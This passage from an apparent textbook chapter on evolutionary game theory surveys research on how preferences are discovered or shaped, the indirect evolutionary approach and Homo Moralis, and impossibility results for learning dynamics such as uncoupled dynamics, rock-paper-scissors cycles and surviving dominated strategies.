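*Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* (2009) offers some experimental support for that hope. People often treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. As Plott had predicted, feedback made a difference. Over repeated choices, the weights participants gave to chances moved closer to the true probabilities, but only when they saw the result of each gamble immediately.

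Other experiments have been less favourable. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues found violations often persisted when people repeated the same tasks for pay, sometimes in markets. One of their studies examined preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. The results made Sugden and his co-authors doubt that repeated markets generally reveal preferences free of such anomalies, even among the traders who determine the price.

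### Discovered or made up along the way?

When practice makes people's choices more consistent, they may have discovered a preference they already had, formed a new one, or learned a rule of thumb such as multiplying each prize by its probability. If they already had the preference, they should reach it wherever they start, but if they form it as they go, where they start may affect where they end up.

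Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

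They then had participants listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds and say whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Over nine trials, participants named the least they would accept to listen to noises lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them did not close. An observer who saw only one group's answers would have thought these people had stable preferences about noise.

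The size of this effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment with ordinary goods in 2012 and found that the arbitrary number had only a very weak influence, and none on the value people put on lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect than the original study had.

Market prices can also influence preferences. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden asked whether market experience helps people act on their own underlying preferences or whether their valuations adjust to the prices they see. They called the second possibility "shaping" and found evidence of it in people's bids. Bidders whose valuations converge on the market price may therefore be influencing one another rather than each discovering what a gamble is worth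 to them.

Even people with fixed preferences may never discover all of them. In *Preference Discovery* (2020), Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig gave participants rough guesses about how much they would earn from various fictitious goods. Participants could learn a good's true value only by consuming it. They learned most of the values but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as time went on. They also came to underestimate the goods, because people who expect too much of a good try it and learn its true value, while people who expect too little don't try it.

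The same can happen in the stag hunt. Suppose a team success would be worth 5 to Sheila, as in the table, but she expects it to be worth 2. She slacks even if she is certain that Bruce will work hard, because she knows a quiet week is worth 3. She therefore never experiences a success and never learns its true value. Fictitious play does not correct this mistake, because it improves only her forecast of what Bruce will do.

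### What a payoff can mean

If people form preferences while choosing, the payoffs in a learning model must represent something other than existing preferences. They might measure the satisfaction a player feels at the time. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a player responds to each result, but the payoffs may then change during play.

In the stag hunt, high effort dies out under the replicator dynamic if only half the workers choose it. But if they come to value success at 8 instead of 5, high effort yields 4 on average against 3 for low effort, and it spreads. The share of workers needed for high effort to spread falls from 0.6 to 0.375, so the outcome depends on whether their preferences change before the share drops below the new threshold. A model with fixed payoffs cannot represent this effect of timing.

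Money avoids the problem, because an experimenter can count it and it stays the same throughout, but it leaves out everything else people care about. Binmore hoped that this omission would matter less as people gained experience. In a passage Lehtinen quotes, he suggests that people may simply maximise money once they have finished learning. He also points out that behaviour in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma changes a lot with experience, so a theory of preferences fitted to beginners will fail to predict what they do later. Lehtinen replies that maximising money is a psychological hypothesis like any other, since otherwise people would not need to learn it.

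Another option is to infer payoffs from the choices people settle on, but those choices depend on the learning rule as well as on what people like. In Schlag's example, people who copy anyone who did better end up choosing a certain payoff of 1 over a gamble with an average payoff of 2. An observer would conclude that they dislike risk, although each may only have been trying to do as well as possible.

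Kahneman suggested in correspondence with Sugden that people sometimes have a view about which of their conflicting choices reflects what they really prefer. He and Tversky had asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and after losing the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, but changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said yes in both cases. Kahneman took this to show that people regarded their answer about the cash as closer to their true preference.

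In other cases, such as when the experimenter described the same choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, people who noticed that their choices conflicted had no answer. Kahneman concluded that their preferences were incomplete. For a game theorist, this would mean leaving some cells of the payoff table empty. Sugden was more sceptical about whether people have a "true self" to consult.

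Copying also brings back the problem of comparing one person's payoffs with another's. According to *Evolutionary game theory, interpersonal comparisons and natural selection*, theorists can avoid this problem by redefining how strategies spread and what selects them, but the process then no longer resembles natural selection. *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* accepts this departure, noting that when individuals select their own strategies, payoffs can represent preferences and comparisons between people may not be needed.

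### Sugden's critique of the evolutionary turn

In *The Evolutionary Turn in Game Theory* (2001), Sugden argued that the shift from rational players to evolving ones was less radical than it looked. An earlier essay, quoted in Collins's *Spontaneous order*, describes the classical player as sitting alone in a room, knowing nothing about the other player "except his utility function and that he is ..." Evolutionary theorists dropped this isolation but largely kept the utility function, and they went on deriving results from assumptions instead of investigating how people learn.

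The utility function causes trouble in evolutionary models because it was designed to summarise consistent choices, whereas these models explain choices by their success. If a higher payoff only means that a person would choose that outcome, the explanation is only that people learn to choose what they would choose. Defining success as pleasure, money or approval avoids this circularity, but people who learn from such payoffs need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Whether they do is a question for experiments, and the common ratio effect is a reason for doubt.

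Sugden has also argued that learning from experience depends on which similarities people notice. Suppose Bruce and Sheila have met several times at restaurant B, which is both the nearer restaurant and the Italian one. In another town, the nearer restaurant is Indian and the Italian one is farther away. Their experience gives them a reason to choose either restaurant, and the payoffs do not show whether they should go to the nearer one or the Italian one. Gintis's objection about unprecedented encounters raised a related difficulty.

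Some later research answers the criticism that theorists neglected evidence. Traulsen and colleagues tried to measure how people revise their strategies, and the black-box experiments tested particular features of trial-and-error learning. The question about payoffs is harder to answer, because both lines of research used money as the payoff.

### Selection among preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari offered a different account of where preferences come from. In their "indirect evolutionary approach", players know their own preferences and choose rationally. Their choices lead to material payoffs, such as money or offspring, which may differ from what the players care about. Preferences that bring higher material payoffs then become more common, so selection changes behaviour only indirectly, by changing preferences.

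Bicchieri's seller, who can ask 1 or 2 for something worth 3 to the buyer, illustrates the idea. He asks an ordinary buyer for 2, and the buyer accepts and gains 1. Suppose some buyers resent a high price so much that paying 2 would feel like an overall loss of 0.5, so they would refuse. If the seller can recognise these buyers, he asks them for 1 and they gain 2. Their resentment is sincere and not a tactic, but it makes them richer because it makes their refusal credible.

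If the seller cannot recognise resentful buyers and they are rare, he asks everybody for 2. Resentful buyers then refuse and get nothing, while ordinary buyers gain 1, so resentment dies out. But if more than half the buyers are resentful, the seller earns more by asking 1, because asking 2 brings him 2 from each ordinary buyer and nothing from the others. All buyers then gain 2, and selection no longer works against resentment. The two types of buyer would fare differently only if a seller asked for 2 by mistake.

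The advantage of being recognised as resentful also encourages imitation. A buyer who looks resentful but would accept 2 also gets the low price, and does better than a truly resentful buyer whenever a seller asks for 2 anyway. Resentment can therefore last only if it is hard to fake.

### When others can see what a player wants

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compare what happens when players who meet at random in pairs always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives the highest average payoff players can get when they all behave alike. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable.

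In the stag hunt, universal slacking is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. But suppose a few newcomers want to work hard with one another and slack with everyone else, and that they recognise each other in one meeting out of a hundred. They get 5 in those meetings and 3 in the rest, so they do better than the slackers. Dekel and colleagues proved that any visibility of preferences, however slight, can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable.

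Visibility also affects the common argument, described by Mailath, that market forces drive out any firm that does not maximise profits. In Vega-Redondo's example, the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 10, and two firms each earn 900 in the Cournot equilibrium. Suppose one manager enjoys selling so much that each unit is worth 15 to her beyond the profit. If her rival knows this, she produces 40 and he cuts back to 25. Her firm then earns 1,000 and his earns 625, so she makes more profit than she would if she cared only about profit.

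If the rival thinks she is an ordinary manager, he stays at 30 and she produces 37.5. Her firm then earns about 844, more than his 675 but less than the 900 each firm earns in a market with two ordinary managers. Selection among many such markets would work against her. The argument Mailath describes is therefore safest when managers cannot see one another's motives.

When preferences are hidden, the approach may seem redundant. *Smart Transformations* (2015) quotes the verdict that it then "leads to no new results". If people meet at random and others cannot respond to what a player wants, she can gain nothing by wanting something other than material success, and the analysis returns to the Nash equilibria of the original game.

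### A partly moral player

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped that condition. They kept preferences hidden but allowed people to be more likely to meet others like themselves, as happens when relatives or neighbours share inherited or learned traits. Selection then favours a player who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what she would get if everyone acted as she does. If *κ* is the weight on this moral concern, her utility is

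(1 − *κ*) × her own payoff + *κ* × the payoff if her partner did the same as she does.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gives her 5, but if both defected she would get 1. Her utility is therefore 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, or 5 − 4*κ*. Cooperating with a defector gives her 0, but if both cooperated she would get 3, so her utility is 3*κ*. The whole table is:

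| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3*κ* |
| Defect | 5 − 4*κ* | 1 |

She returns cooperation if 3 is at least 5 − 4*κ*, so *κ* must be at least one half. She cooperates with a defector if 3*κ* is at least 1, so *κ* need only be at least one third. With *κ* at 0.4, unlike a tit for tat player, she would cooperate with a defector but exploit a cooperator. Her moral concern favours cooperation equally in both cases, but cooperating lowers her own payoff by 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) and by only 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1).

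The threshold of one half assumes that she must either cooperate or defect. If she could also randomise, she would need a weight of at least two thirds to cooperate fully with a cooperator. Partial defection does less harm than full defection when everybody does it, because two players who each cooperate at random half the time still average 2.25 each.

To see why selection favours such a player, let *σ* be the probability that a person with a rare trait meets another who has it because like tends to meet like. Otherwise, her partner is typical of the population. Rare cooperators among defectors average 3*σ*, while the defectors get 1. Rare defectors among cooperators average 5(1 − *σ*) + *σ*, or 5 − 4*σ*, while the cooperators get 3. These are the entries in the moral player's table with *σ* in place of *κ*. A player whose moral weight equals *σ* therefore wants what selection rewards, without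 knowing *σ* or who her partner is.

Alger and Weibull proved in general that the preference with *κ* equal to *σ* is evolutionarily stable and that preferences leading to different behaviour are not. If people meet at random, *σ* is zero and the stable player is selfish. Among siblings who inherit a rare trait from the same parent, *σ* is about one half, just enough for cooperation in this game. The result fits Skyrms's finding that equal division becomes more common when people tend to meet others who make the same demand.

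Boris van Leeuwen and Alger looked for this kind of morality in a laboratory study published in 2024, estimating people's preferences from their choices in social dilemmas. They found that groups of participants combined moral concern with concern about other people's payoffs. Pure selfishness and moral concern alone both fit such choices badly.

### Mistaken perceptions and adjustable payoffs

In these models, selection shapes what players want in one game at a time. *Smart Transformations* instead compares general ways of evaluating payoffs by how well they do on average across many games. It finds that players who minimise regret can do better than players who maximise payoffs, if both know nothing about what others will do and the payoff maximisers fall back on the safest strategy. Regret is the difference between what a player got and the most she could have got against the same opposing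 move.

In the lunch game, going to A when the partner goes to B means missing a payoff of 2, while going to B when the partner goes to A means missing only 1. Two players who minimise their largest possible regret therefore both go to B and get 2 each. Cautious players who look at the worst outcome find a 0 at both restaurants, and if they choose at random, they get 0.75 on average with each other. A player who misdescribes her goals to herself by minimising regret can earn more than one who describes them accurately.

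Mistakes about facts can have similar effects. In *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), players choose rationally according to their own perceptions of the costs and benefits, and selection acts on those perceptions. Suppose five people can each invest one coin in a common fund that triples the money and divides it equally. Each coin returns 0.6 to the person who invests it, so a selfish player who perceived this correctly would keep hers. If Sheila thinks the coin costs her 0.5 and returns 0.8, she invests it and actually loses 0.4.

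Selection can act on perceptions only when they change what people do. Somebody who thinks the coin costs 0.6 and returns 0.5 behaves like somebody who thinks it costs 0.9 and returns 0.1, so both get the same material payoff. Salahshour finds that a wide variety of perceptions evolves and that a few people hold extreme ones. People can also take others' perceptions into account. If Sheila gives equal weight to her own perceived net benefit of 0.3 and her group's average of −0.4, she arrives at −0.05 and keeps her coin. She would look like a conditional cooperator, contributing in some groups and not in others, although her preferences are entirely selfish.

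This kind of player resembles the confused participants in Burton-Chellew and West's account of public goods experiments, but the confusion comes from selection rather than inexperience. Salahshour also finds that diversity often reduces contributions, especially when contributing is very costly to the individual. Selection may or may not favour accurate perception, as with sensitivity to payoffs in Couto and colleagues' 2026 model.

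Payoffs may depend on what a player is used to. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, survey models of "adaptive" utility inspired by neuroscience, which treat utility as something the brain implements and adjusts to circumstances. They trace the origins of utility to before the hunting and gathering that, in their view, refined people's attitudes to risk and delay. If utility adapts, a worker used to a payoff of 5 may be disappointed by a payoff of 3 from a quiet week, while one used to 0 may see it as a success. The first worker would then be less likely to slack again and the second more likely. In Young's model, trial-and-error players also judge each payoff against a benchmark, but the payoffs themselves stay fixed.

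## From 2003: what no learning rule can guarantee

Even if every player has fixed payoffs and knows them exactly, experience may not lead to equilibrium. Shapley showed this for fictitious play in 1964 with a game in which play cycles, and later theorists found games in which many other sensible learning rules fail. Some better rule might still have led to equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a very large class does, and traced the failure to players not knowing one another's payoffs.

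### Players who cannot see one another's payoffs

In Hart and Mas-Colell's model, each player has a mixed strategy that everyone can see and that changes smoothly over time. A rule is uncoupled if a player's changes depend on everyone's current strategies and her own payoff function, but not on anybody else's payoffs. The rule can otherwise be as sophisticated or as crude as one likes. It succeeds if it leads to equilibrium from every starting point and if small departures from equilibrium die away at a steady rate. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule succeeds in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. If players knew one another's payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move towards it.

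One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan. Bruce, Sheila and Matt each go to restaurant A or B. Bruce wants to avoid Sheila, Sheila wants to avoid Matt, and Matt wants to avoid Bruce. Each player scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the only equilibrium, each of them chooses a restaurant by tossing a coin.

Now suppose Matt gets 1.5 instead of 1 when he avoids Bruce by going to A. For Matt to be indifferent between A and B, Bruce must go to A with probability 0.6, because 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Sheila and Matt still toss coins. Bruce's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on Matt's payoffs, which Bruce does not know.

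If the rule works in the changed game, Bruce must stay at 60 percent whenever the other two are at 50. But in the original game, Bruce has the same payoffs and sees the same strategies, so he stays at 60 percent there too. The same argument applies to 55 or 45 percent, and to Sheila and Matt, so no player corrects their own departure from 50 percent while the other two stay at 50.

This prevents convergence because, if every starting point in a small cloud around the equilibrium converged to it, the cloud's volume would have to shrink. How fast it shrinks depends on how strongly each player corrects her own departures, and here nobody does. The cloud may get longer and thinner, but it cannot close in on the equilibrium, so some players who start nearby move away. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), which concerns learning in a quantum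 setting, restates the argument in similar terms, with a hidden parameter in another player's payoffs controlling each player's equilibrium strategy.

The theorem assumes nothing about rationality. It also qualifies Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's choices are in equilibrium. An uncoupled learner has the same information, but that doesn't guarantee she will reach equilibrium.

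### Regret and a weaker equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell had already found an uncoupled rule that always reaches a correlated equilibrium, which is less demanding than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, chance draws a combination of strategies, each player learns only her own part, and nobody can gain by doing something else, given what she can infer from her part about the others. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which she can infer nothing. For example, suppose Bruce and Sheila toss a coin before lunch and both go to A on heads and to B on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, and they average 1.5 each, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

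Their rule, regret matching, comes from *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Suppose Sheila went to A for six of her last ten lunches, and Bruce was at A for two of those six and at B for the other four. She received 2 from those six lunches and would have received 8 at B. Her regret is the difference, 6, divided by all ten lunches, which is 0.6. If she went to A last time, she now switches to B with a probability proportional to this regret, such as 0.6/5 = 0.12, and otherwise goes to A again. If she has no regret, she repeats her choice.

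If everybody does this, the long-run frequencies of the players' combined choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. As Sheila's regret vanishes, B would have been no better than A on the days when she chose A. A correlated equilibrium requires the same of a player whose part is A. The players need no coin, because their shared history links their choices. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that there must be some coordination, either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

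The result concerns the frequencies of play, so the players may keep changing their actions from day to day. To calculate regret, a player needs to know her own payoff function and the others' past actions. Hart and Mas-Colell later dropped this requirement. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, players know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received, and the frequencies still approach correlated equilibria.

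### Circles in rock-paper-scissors

A little algebra explains the loops and spirals of rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamic. Suppose a win adds *a* to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts *b*, and a tie changes nothing. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, Rock's average payoff is *as* − *bp*, and the other two follow the same pattern. The three payoffs add up to *a* − *b*, and the population's average payoff is (*a* − *b*)*Q*, where *Q* = *rp* + *ps* + *sr*.

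Each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average. The product *r* × *p* × *s* grows at the sum of the three rates, which is

(*a* − *b*)(1 − 3*Q*).

*Q* is 1/3 when the shares are equal and smaller otherwise, so the second bracket is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The product is largest at the equilibrium and falls to zero when any move disappears. It therefore shows whether the population is moving inwards or outwards. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, *Q* is 0.31 and the results are:

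| A win adds | A loss costs | Growth rate of the product | Path of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +7% | Spirals in towards equal shares |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Closed loop |
| 1 | 2 | −7% | Spirals out towards the edge |

On a closed loop, play never reaches equilibrium, but the average shares over the loop equal the equilibrium shares. Each share ends the loop where it began, so its average growth rate is zero. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, Rock grows at the rate *s* − *p*, so Scissors and Paper must have the same average share. The same reasoning for the other moves gives each an average of one third. Someone who saw only the averages would think the population was in equilibrium.

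### Cycles in the laboratory

Early experiments found little sign of these cycles. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) added a useless fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors and had people play in randomly chosen pairs for 80 or more rounds. Players' choices were noisy, and the study reported no cycles. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues also found none in 30 sessions of 100 rounds.

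Cason and colleagues then let people adjust continuously, as the theory assumes, in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013, published in a journal in 2014). Eleven groups of eight people played in three-minute periods. Each person faced the group's average strategy and could choose any mixture of the three moves by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed each mixture's current payoff. Players therefore had all the information an uncoupled rule uses. Moving from one pure strategy to another took ten seconds in the "slow" version and no noticeable time in the "instant" version. In two other versions, people chose only once every nine seconds.

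In the stable game, a win paid 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss paid 6 or 12 less. The unstable game swapped these amounts, so losses mattered more than wins. Both have the same equilibrium, in which people play Rock and Paper a quarter of the time each and Scissors half the time, and earn 48. But if people in the unstable game keep moving towards their best reply, they end up circling a triangular loop like Shapley's. Its average over time gives a rival prediction. The table compares both predictions with some of the results:

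| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| Average of the loop, unstable game | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Stable game, slow | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Stable game, one pure choice every 9 seconds | 25% | 32% | 43% | 47.6 |
| Unstable game, slow | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
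| Unstable game, one pure choice every 9 seconds | 21% | 34% | 46% | 50.7 |

Time averages came fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, but statistical tests rejected an exact match in all nine combinations of game and version. In the unstable game, the averages deviated towards the loop's average, and in three of the five conditions the tests could not reject a match with it.

When people could adjust continuously, the groups cycled. In the instant version of the stable game, for example, a group's average strategy crossed a line beside the equilibrium 24 times per period in the predicted direction and 6 times in the other. When Cason and colleagues changed the payoffs to reverse the direction of the best replies, the cycles reversed too. Cycles were larger in the unstable game, though smaller than the loop that exact best replies would produce. In the stable game with choices every nine seconds,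 the researchers detected no consistent direction.

The theory predicted that cycles would die out in the stable game, but in the continuous versions the groups were still circling about 0.1 from equilibrium in the later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that this is because people respond imprecisely and move in steps large enough to overshoot. Learning with good information kept these groups near equilibrium on average, but they did not settle there within the 15 minutes they spent on each game.

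### The feeble twin

Perpetual cycling also weakens a prediction that seems much safer than equilibrium, namely that people stop using strictly dominated strategies. Akin had shown that the replicator dynamic eliminates them. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that any dynamic fails to do so in some games if it meets four conditions:

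- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or in the population's behaviour cause only small changes in how fast people switch.
- Positive correlation: while the population is changing, better-paid strategies tend to grow faster.
- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- Innovation: out of equilibrium, if a strategy that nobody uses is a best reply, some people start using it.

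Their argument starts from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more than a win adds, then introduces a "feeble twin" of Scissors as a fourth strategy. The twin beats Paper and loses to Rock, as Scissors does, but its payoff is always slightly lower, so it is strictly dominated.

Suppose a win has a payoff of 1, a loss has a payoff of −2, and the twin's payoff is always 0.3 lower than that of Scissors. If 20 percent of people play Rock, 60 percent Paper, 10 percent Scissors and 10 percent the twin, the average payoffs are −1 for Rock, −0.2 for Paper, 0.2 for Scissors and −0.1 for the twin. Suppose also that people who reconsider pick another strategy at random and switch if its payoff is higher, with a probability proportional to the gain. The twin then spreads, because it loses users only to Scissors and gains them from Rock and Paper, which 80 percent of people play.

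Later Rock becomes common again, and Scissors and the twin decline together. If play settled down, payoffs would too, and people would abandon the twin. But the cycle keeps returning to conditions in which the twin does better than most people's current strategy.

The proof for rules of this kind first gives the twin the same payoff as Scissors. The population then ends up in a cycle in which the two have equal shares. Their combined share rises above one third at some point in each cycle, so the twin's share rises above one sixth. Lowering the twin's payoff by a tiny amount shifts the cycle only slightly, so the twin survives. The general theorem covers every dynamic that meets the four conditions. To prove it, Hofbauer and Sandholm built a game in which all these dynamics cycle and the twin's share stays above some positive level, which may be lower than one sixth.

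The twin can survive even when its payoff is well below that of Scissors. With wins of 1 and losses of 2, numerical calculations for the rule just described show that its share still returns to 10 percent or more when its payoff is 0.31 lower, and to 5 percent or more when it is 0.47 lower. If people compare each strategy's payoff with the population's average instead of their own payoff, the corresponding gaps are 0.14 and 0.19.

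Under the replicator dynamic, people find strategies only by meeting others who use them, so the ratio of Scissors to its dominated twin keeps growing and the twin dies out. But Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated that the twin can survive if copying has nine tenths of the weight in people's revisions and direct comparison has one tenth. Mertikopoulos and Viossat give a similar explanation for why dominated strategies survive under some copying rules. Unlike the standard rules, these favour strategies because they are rare, or because they are common.

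Hofbauer and Sandholm accept the objection that anybody who noticed the twin was dominated would stop using it, but they doubt that people in large, complicated games can compare every strategy's payoffs in every situation. Players who calculate exact best replies never choose the twin, so whether it survives depends on how much players know about their own payoffs.

### A game that defeats even fully informed players

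Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem left open whether a rule could succeed in every game if it used everybody's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in one sense none can. They consider any rule that moves players continuously from their current strategies, without chance or memory, and leaves them where they are at every Nash equilibrium. Their counterexample has two players and three strategies, with these payoffs for either player:

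| Own choice | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The pure equilibria, written with Bruce's choice first, are XX, XZ, YZ, YY, ZY and ZX. Each differs from the next by one player's choice, and ZX differs from XX in the same way. The player whose choice differs is indifferent between the two options, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed ring.

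The possible pairs of mixed strategies form a solid shape without holes. A rule that drew every point smoothly into the ring would squeeze this solid into a thin tube around the ring. The tube has a hole through the middle, and a solid without a hole can't be turned into a tube without tearing it. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with a mathematical tool called the Conley index, whose value would have to be the same for the solid and the tube if such a rule existed.

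The conclusion depends on what counts as convergence. Suppose the rule sends everybody straight to YY, except players already at another equilibrium, who stay put. Every path then ends at an equilibrium. But tiny nudges could move the players along the ring away from YY and then off it. The rule would then carry them through non-equilibrium play back to YY, and this cycle could repeat forever. Milionis and colleagues' definition excludes such rules by requiring a quantity that falls along every path outside equilibrium and stays constant around the ring.

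A second limit is that the game relies on exact ties, which almost no game has. The 2022 preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* extends the result to a less rare family of games by considering convergence to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, convergence fails in some games even if players count as in equilibrium when they could gain up to about 0.09 by switching. This version makes a stronger assumption, that the rule also leaves players where they are at every approximate equilibrium.

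For games without ties, one successful rule is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show why this rule is no use as a theory of learning. It requires finding the equilibrium first, and computer scientists know no fast method that does this for every game. A fast way to compute the rule's direction would give them one, because the direction from any point defines a line through the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues found a fast method for locating equilibria on a given line.

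They conjecture that every convergent rule has this problem, meaning that if players could compute each step quickly, there would be a fast way to find equilibria in general. The conjecture does not follow from the known difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule whose steps are quick to compute might need an astronomical number of them. Biggar and colleagues proved that one standard kind of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only the steps it produces, cannot establish the conjecture unless finding equilibria is easy.

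### What still works

Each positive result drops an assumption of the impossibility theorems. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in zero-sum and potential games, a player's own payoffs carry information about the other player's, and uncoupled rules converge. Foster and Young's hat rule and Young's trial-and-error rule use chance and require only that players be in or near equilibrium most of the time.

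Memory can also help players reach equilibrium. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell combined random experiments with a record of the last two rounds. A player repeats her action if nobody changed actions between those rounds and hers was a best reply. Otherwise, she picks at random. In any game with a pure equilibrium, the players eventually reach one and stay there.

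If players remember only one round, this can fail. A player who is already giving a best reply may be in equilibrium for all she knows, so a rule that stays at equilibrium once it gets there must have her keep her strategy. Play can then get stuck in a loop in which the same few people keep changing theirs. If she remembers two rounds, she can see that someone else has just changed strategy and start trying others herself. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) found that such loops are rarely a problem when there are many players, because a simple rule then reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

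Players may still take a very long time to reach equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that in games where each player has two actions, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. This bound applies to the hardest games, and people may mostly play easier ones.

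Another group of rules has players respond to trends as well as to current play. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) showed that every mixed equilibrium is stable under some rule of this type, but that every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example in which four players use a version of the replicator dynamic that anticipates where play is heading. The rule can reach the equilibrium of one game but not that of a second game, which has the same payoff tables and equilibrium but a different pattern of who affects whom.
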